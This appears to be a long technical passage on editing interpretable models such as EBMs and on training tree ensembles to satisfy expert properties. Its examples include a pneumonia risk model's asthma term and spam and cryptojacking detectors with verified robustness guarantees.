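Suppose a hospital treats pneumonia patients at home if their predicted risk of death is below 15%. The table shows invented scores for a patient with asthma, chronic lung disease and wheezing.

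| Term | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Asthma | −0.4 | 0 |
| Chronic lung disease | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Asthma and wheezing (pair) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| All other terms | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Total score | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| Predicted risk | 10% | 14% |

The edit raises the predicted risk, but the hospital still sends the patient home. The other two negative terms may reflect the same intensive treatment as the asthma term. Without them, the score would be −1.3 and the predicted risk 21%.

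Pair terms can still carry a pattern after an editor has removed it from a curve. Caruana and colleagues show five of their model's ten pair terms, and none of the five involves asthma. But Charran (2023) points out in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* that EBMs in general can learn spurious interactions with redundant features. The edited earthquake model needed changes to its pair tables as well as its curves.

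*Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes a pattern that remained after an edit. Its EBM searches satellite images for overshooting tops, the domes that strong updraughts push above a storm cloud. The researchers lowered the brightness curve where it gave high scores to dark pixels, but left the pair tables alone. The table for brightness and temperature still gave high scores to dark, cold pixels. This was useful because some of these pixels were tops in shadow, but with asthma the same mechanism would preserve the error.

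An editor can delete the asthma curve and every pair term that includes asthma. This guarantees that two patients get the same score if they differ only in whether their record lists asthma. The guarantee requires setting both entries of the curve to zero. Because the term averages zero over all patients, the entry for people without asthma is slightly positive, so zeroing only the entry for people with asthma would leave asthma looking mildly protective.

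Even the complete deletion does not set a lower limit on an asthma patient's predicted risk. If the patient's other terms add up to zero, the score equals the constant, −2.1, and the predicted risk is 11%, which is below the hospital's threshold.

Removing the asthma feature before training could make matters worse, because the terms for wheezing or chronic lung disease could then capture more of these patients' high survival rate. If asthma is included in training, its own term can capture much of the effect, and an editor can then delete that term. The manual for the software package *ebm* similarly recommends making curves monotone after training instead of constraining them during it.

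### A rule that forbids the low-risk label

A hospital that wants to be certain can add the expert rule "if the patient has asthma, never predict low risk". This is a pointwise property that a minimum score can enforce. A risk of 15% corresponds to a score of about −1.73, so the program raises any lower score to −1.73 if the patient has asthma. The patient in the example then reaches the threshold for admission, with or without the edit. Like other overrides, the rule still holds after retraining, as long as it applies regardless of the model's confidence.

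A drawback of the rule is that the hospital must admit every asthma patient with pneumonia, however mild the case. Caruana and colleagues note that hospitals are dangerous places, especially for people with weak immune systems, and that patients at low risk are safer at home. Deleting the asthma term is less drastic, and the decision then depends on the other features. The rule also does not cover patients with chronic lung disease but no asthma, who may face the same problem. The two methods work well together because clinicians can read the curves to find which further rules the hospital needs.

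Past records cannot measure the benefit of either method. Few asthma patients in them died, so raising these patients' predicted risk will tend to lower the measured accuracy. This matters for programs that suggest edits, such as the one in a user study in *Editable XAI* (2026), which helped one participant improve the accuracy of a decision tree they had written from 66.0% to 73.8%. On the pneumonia records, a program that looked for more accurate edits could well suggest restoring the lower predicted risk for asthma patients.

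### Who establishes that the rule is right

The rule guarantees only the label, not an available bed, effective treatment or the patient's survival. It improves outcomes only if asthma patients do better in hospital than at home, and the pneumonia records can't be used to check this because doctors rarely left such patients untreated. Sending some of them home at random would test it, but Caruana and colleagues point out that such experiments are usually unethical, so the rule rests on clinical judgement.

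Later studies of asthma and death do not settle the matter:

- In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, 21.6% of sepsis patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. All of them were critically ill, so direct admission to intensive care is not an obvious explanation for the difference. Among patients with an acute worsening of their asthma, 6 of 17 died.
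- For COVID-19 patients in Spain, *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* found 22% lower odds of death with asthma. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality*, which combined seven studies from several continents, found no significant difference.
- In *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality*, people with asthma and pneumonia had a death rate 1.56 times that of a comparison group without asthma. Pneumonia itself may account for much of this.

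So asthma patients may have a lower risk than the clinicians assumed, at least when they receive hospital care. The admission rule depends on how asthma patients treated in hospital compare with similar patients treated at home, and none of these studies makes that comparison.

Experts also disagree about which patterns are wrong. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than those with slightly more. Five of the seven found this plausible, because such applicants may have little experience with loans. Of these five, two raised the score anyway, one left it alone, and one wanted to consult finance experts first. One of the two who raised it thought applicants should not be penalized for having no debt.

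*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) reports the same difficulty in a hospital. Two senior physicians and a developer spent four hours inspecting an EBM that predicts which patients will soon return to intensive care. They removed 18 of its 85 terms, including all five pair terms, which they could not interpret. They also found that the hospital had changed how it measured blood clotting, which made five curves useless for future patients.

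The AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680 after the inspection. But the model had already reached 0.681 before the developers added the pair terms, so the gain probably came from removing pair terms rather than from the physicians' judgement of individual curves. The team noticed that they tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence and trusted the algorithm more when a curve was hard to understand. They expected that other reviewers would often remove different curves.

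## Spam and cryptojacking detectors: training an ensemble to satisfy expert properties

An expert can also write down requirements in advance and let the training algorithm change the model until it satisfies them, rather than repair a finished model by hand as the clinicians did with the pneumonia model. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), Chen, Liao and colleagues did this for three detectors of online abuse.

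Past test cases are a poor guide to future attacks because attackers adapt. If Twitter blocks accounts that post many links, spammers can mix in harmless tweets. A robustness proof like those for the collision classifier covers only a box around each test case, so an attacker can choose an input outside all the boxes. Chen and colleagues therefore wanted properties that hold for every possible input.

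### Five properties that limit an attacker

Let F(x) be the detector's score for an input x. The detector classifies x as malicious if F(x) is at least 0, and the logistic function g turns the score into a probability. Some features are "low-cost", meaning that an attacker can change them with almost no effort, such as the number of tweets. Each property compares two inputs, x and x′:

- Monotonicity: if x′ differs from x only in having a larger value of a chosen feature, then F(x) ≤ F(x′). For other features, the expert may require the opposite direction.
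- Stability: if x and x′ differ only in a chosen feature, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c.
- High confidence: if g(F(x)) ≥ 0.98 and x′ differs from x only in low-cost features, then F(x′) ≥ 0.
- Redundancy: the expert sorts the low-cost features into groups. Changing features in only one group must not be enough to escape a detection made with 98% confidence.
- Small neighbourhood: if no feature differs by more than ε standard deviations, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c × ε.

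A probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.89. The high confidence property therefore holds if no change in the low-cost features can lower the score by more than 3.89.

Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 offers of Twitter accounts on an underground forum to decide which features are expensive to change. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those advertised with longer names. Prices also rose with the number of followers. The experts therefore required that more followers never raise the spam score, so a spammer who wants to lower the score this way has to pay for more followers.

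### What a rule about one input cannot see

Suppose a detector gives a spam account a score of 4.5 when 90% of its tweets contain links. The spammer reduces the share to 20%, and the score drops to −0.5. This violates the high confidence property, but a rule that receives only the second version can't compare it with the first, and an account with few links could well be genuine. If the rule flagged this account, it would also have to flag every genuine account with the same features. The self-correcting layer for aircraft advisories has the same limitation.

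A program can repair some of these violations by running the model on several inputs. Suppose adding web workers (a website's background threads) should never lower the site's score, but the model returns 0.8, 0.3 and 1.2 for one, two and three workers. Replacing each score with the highest score for that many workers or fewer gives 0.8, 0.8 and 1.2. A tree ensemble's score changes only at its thresholds, so a finite number of runs is enough. But with seven such features and ten thresholds each, a single prediction could take 11⁷ runs, or about 19 million. Building the property into the model avoids these extra runs.

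### Training against violations

Chen and colleagues use a "logic ensemble", which replaces trees with clauses, each with a list of conditions and a value. The score is the sum of the values of all clauses whose conditions hold. In their example, one clause adds −1.99 if a website has fewer than 1.5 web workers and does not use WebAssembly, a format for running fast code in a browser. A tree can be converted into one clause per leaf, but clauses may also overlap or leave some inputs uncovered, so training can change them in ways that a tree's structure would not allow.

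The training repeats four steps:

1. XGBoost adds a tree to the ensemble without regard to the properties.
2. A solver searches for two inputs that together violate a property. It represents every test, such as "x < 5", by one yes/no variable for each of the two inputs. Once the solver proves that no violations remain, the program returns to step 1 until it has added the planned number of trees.
3. The program turns each violation it finds into a constraint on the clause values.
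4. It trains the ensemble for one pass through the data, subject to all the constraints collected so far, and returns to step 2.

Step 4 uses gradient descent, which needs smooth functions. So the program replaces the sharp tests with steep curves during training and restores the sharp tests before the next check.

One example concerns cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The solver finds a violation in which a site with WebAssembly scores higher with one web worker than with three. The new constraint is R₁ ≤ R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are the values of the clauses that the one-worker and three-worker inputs activate. This removes the violation for every pair of inputs that activates those same clauses. After one training pass, the solver finds no further violations. Another example, about the stability of a spam score, needs more than one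 pass.

The guarantee comes from the last check, so it applies to any classifier the method returns. The method can also report failure if the constraints contradict each other. The five properties above cannot contradict each other, because an ensemble whose clause values are all 0 satisfies them all. Such an ensemble gives all inputs the same score, so the practical danger is a loss of accuracy.

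The method accepts any requirement of the form "if the inputs meet this condition, their scores lie in this convex set". A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Upper limits on scores, comparisons between scores, and bans that apply to one input at a time, such as "never flag this kind of account", all qualify. A requirement that a score be either below −1 or above 1 does not qualify.

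### Detection rates and training time

The cryptojacking dataset has 4,000 websites with seven features each. The spam account dataset has 40,000 accounts with 15 features each, and the spam link dataset has 422,672 links with 25 features each. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | Model | Trained to satisfy | Malicious cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking | XGBoost | nothing | 100% | 0.3% |
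| | Logic ensemble | all except redundancy | 100% | 3.2% |
| Spam accounts | XGBoost | nothing | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| | XGBoost | monotonicity | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| | Logic ensemble | monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| | Logic ensemble | high confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| | Logic ensemble | all five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| Spam links | XGBoost | nothing | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| | XGBoost | monotonicity | 99.4% | 1.7% |
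| | Logic ensemble | monotonicity | 96.3% | 3.5% |
| | Logic ensemble | high confidence | 97.6% | 5.4% |

When trained to satisfy all five properties, the account detector misses 54 more of every 1,000 spam accounts than ordinary XGBoost does. Chen and colleagues call the effect on performance modest, but the cryptojacking detector's false alarms increase about tenfold. Half the websites in the data are malicious, while nearly all sites on the open web are harmless, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of warnings there.

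The median training time was 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with about a minute for XGBoost. The solver's search for violations takes most of the training time.

If monotonicity is the only requirement, XGBoost's monotone constraints are the better choice, because they are faster and were more accurate on both Twitter tasks. They lowered the account detector's accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 13 points for the earthquake model, probably because the expert's directions agreed better with the patterns in the Twitter data.

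An engineer could also protect a detector by leaving out the low-cost features, so that an attacker could change all of them at once without affecting its predictions. But a tree ensemble without these features found only 79.9% of the spam links, compared with 97.6% for the logic ensemble with the high confidence property. That property protects against changes to one low-cost feature at a time.

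Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks against simulated attacks. Further attacks found violations in all the spam-link networks and most of the others.

### Guarantees about the size of a score

Four of the five properties, all except monotonicity, depend on how large the scores are, while the predictions depend only on whether a score is below 0. Multiplying all the clause values by 0.01 leaves every prediction the same but shrinks the differences between scores to a hundredth. A stability limit that failed before may then hold, although the attacker can evade the detector exactly as before. The probabilities also move towards 50%. If no input reaches 98% after this change, the high confidence and redundancy properties hold too, but without giving any protection.

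The cryptojacking detector has this problem. The experts required that changing any one of its seven features move the score by at most 0.1, so the scores of any two websites differ by at most 0.7. The detector predicts both classes, so its lowest score is below 0. Its highest score is therefore below 0.7, or a probability of about 67%. The high confidence property holds because no website reaches a probability of 98%.

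The stability limit for the Twitter detectors is 8, which allows confident predictions. The results do not show how many spam accounts these detectors flag with at least 98% confidence, so it is unclear how many the property protects. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit from 8 to 2, the share of spam accounts found fell from 86.0% to 83.3%.

### Which constraints survive combination

Enforcing a property on single trees is much easier than enforcing it on a whole ensemble, but it helps only if the property still holds when the trees are combined. Monotonicity still holds when trees are added together, as in the earthquake models. Stability does too, but the limits add up, so ten trees that can each change the score by at most 0.8 can together change it by at most 8.

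*Output-Constrained Regression Trees* (Tunç, Özese and colleagues, 2024) studies trees that predict several numbers at once, such as the deliveries to several shops. Most models that satisfy a constraint on all their training examples may still violate it on new ones. A tree satisfies the constraint on every input if all its leaves do, because each input ends up in one of them. The training algorithm therefore gives each leaf the permitted prediction with the smallest error. A faster version grows an ordinary tree and corrects only the final leaves.

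If every tree's predictions satisfy a convex constraint, so does their average, because an average of permitted points is itself permitted. For example, if each tree's weekly forecasts add up to its quarterly forecast, the averaged weekly forecasts add up to the averaged quarterly forecast. If all the training examples satisfy the constraint, ordinary trees that predict averages of those examples satisfy it without special training.

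Averaging the trees' predictions can violate an either/or constraint even when each tree satisfies it. Suppose a shop must get its whole delivery from one of two warehouses. If one tree predicts (1, 0) and another predicts (0, 1), both predictions are permitted, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), which splits the delivery. The two shares still add up to 1 because that requirement is convex.

Voting on complete answers avoids this, because the winner is always an answer that some tree gave. If the trees vote on each number separately, the combined answer can still break a rule. For example, if at most two of three warehouses may deliver, three trees could predict (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Each warehouse gets two votes, so the combined answer is (1, 1, 1), which has all three delivering.

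If every tree satisfies a rule that bans a class, the forest does too, because no tree votes for that class in the region the rule covers. This condition is stricter than necessary. In Murtovi's small forest, tree 1 votes B wherever x < 3, but the forest never predicts B where y < 2 because the other trees outvote tree 1. For a rule that requires a class, it is enough for more than half of the trees to satisfy it.

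With three or more classes, voting can break monotonicity. Suppose seven trees vote [3, 2, 2] for classes A, B and C, and then vote [3, 4, 0] after some feature increases. Every tree that voted for A still does, but the prediction changes from A to B.

### Satisfying the constraints at every step

Chen and colleagues let the classifier violate the expert's properties during training and then repair it. *SaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2021) instead accepts only models that satisfy the expert's requirements. Its solver treats these requirements as hard constraints, which must hold for all inputs in a stated domain, and the training examples as soft constraints, satisfying as many as it can.

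To handle infinitely many inputs, the solver turns a requirement on the predictions into one on the model's parameters. For example, a · x + b is positive for every positive x if a and b are both positive. Solving the whole problem at once became too slow beyond a few dozen training examples, so SaDe works through small batches:

1. The solver finds parameters that satisfy all the hard constraints and as many of the batch's soft constraints as possible.
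2. The program calculates in which direction each parameter should move to reduce the error on the training data.
3. The solver looks for the next permitted model within a small box in that direction, using the next batch. If it finds none within five seconds, the program turns back and tries the opposite direction.

The program keeps every model it finds and returns the one with the smallest error. Goyal and colleagues report that the returned models predict about as well as models without the guarantee, but they tested only linear models, which have far fewer parameters than tree ensembles.

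By default, SaDe sets the domain by taking each feature's range from the training data. For the pump, this range would be 20 to 95 degrees, so the guarantee would not cover a pump at 200 degrees unless an engineer entered a wider range by hand.

### Glitches and sensitive regions

Most ensembles in use were trained without any such constraints. Two recent tools measure how often their predictions jump.

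*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines a glitch as a sudden change in the output that reverses almost immediately. An admissions model has a glitch if it rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts an otherwise identical one with 8.65. A single jump is not a glitch, since any cut-off grade produces one. Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs that differ in only one feature, with x⁻ < x < x⁺ in that feature, where the output at x is either higher than at both of the others or lower than at both. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps in output divided by the distance from x⁻ to x⁺. A model that is monotone in a feature has no glitches in that feature.

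In a breast cancer model, raising one measure of cell shape from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539 changed the predicted probability of cancer from 80% to 29% and then up to 71%. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense. The solver's example also contains a standard error of −0.6, which is impossible, so it does not describe a real patient. A small positive value in its place may well lead to the same leaves.

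Chandra and colleagues found glitches in all 15 models they tested, the largest of which had 1,000 trees. The share of affected features ranged from one in eight to all of them. Glitches were much rarer near real data. In a search near 2,200 test points for one model, they found 34 glitches and 258 places where a small change altered the prediction. Three of the ten models in this comparison had no glitches near the test points. Searching a whole model for its largest glitch often exceeded the 5,000-second time limit.

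*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of an ensemble's boxes are sensitive to chosen features. A box is sensitive if changing only those features can lead to another box whose score differs by more than a stated gap. The user also limits how many of the ensemble's tests may change their result. In an example with two trees and nine boxes, the only sensitive boxes at a gap of 80 are two neighbours with scores of −15 and 70. If the chosen features are the low-cost ones, a count of zero amounts to a stability guarantee.

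The method uses algebraic decision diagrams, but unlike Forest GUMP's checks, it compares pairs of inputs. Naik and colleagues make a second copy of the diagram with new variables for the chosen features and subtract one from the other. The result contains the difference in score for every pair of inputs.

Building this diagram in one piece worked for only 153 of 3,194 test problems, which involved ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. The tool XCount splits the problem into parts and estimates the total, with at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. It solved 1,552 problems within 30 minutes each, but fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 different tests. Every box counts equally, whether it contains thousands of real cases or none, so the total does not measure how often a sensitive prediction will occur in practice.

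### A new jump at the edge of a rule

An expert rule can undo a property that training has established. Suppose the account detector satisfies the high confidence property, and an expert adds the rule "never flag an account with fewer than ten tweets" because such accounts are hard to judge. In a logic ensemble, the rule is another clause with a large negative value. The table shows invented scores for one spam account.

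| Number of tweets | Score without the rule | Score with the rule | Prediction with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | 4.2 | spam |
| 9 | 4.1 | below 0 | not spam |

A score of 4.2 corresponds to a probability of 98.5%. The rule lets the spammer escape this confident detection by posting one fewer tweet, a change to a single low-cost feature that would otherwise hardly affect the score.

Training the ensemble on both the rule and the property would not resolve their conflict. Any account can cut its tweets to nine, and the rule forbids flagging an account with nine tweets. If the detector had flagged the account with 98% confidence before the cut, the property would require the detector to keep flagging it. The detector can therefore satisfy both only if it never reaches 98% confidence when flagging an account.

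The conflict disappears if the rule's condition uses only high-cost features, as in "never flag an account with more than 100,000 followers". Such a rule applies to both or neither of any two accounts that differ only in low-cost features. If it applies, the detector flags neither account, so there is no confident detection to evade; otherwise, the rule leaves their scores unchanged. If the rule caps the score just below 0, it also preserves monotonicity in followers, for the same reason as the caps in the earthquake example.

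The small neighbourhood property can still fail. For the account detector, it requires the scores of neighbouring accounts to differ by at most 5. If an account with 99,999 followers has a score of 6 and gains two more followers, it enters the rule region and its score falls below 0.
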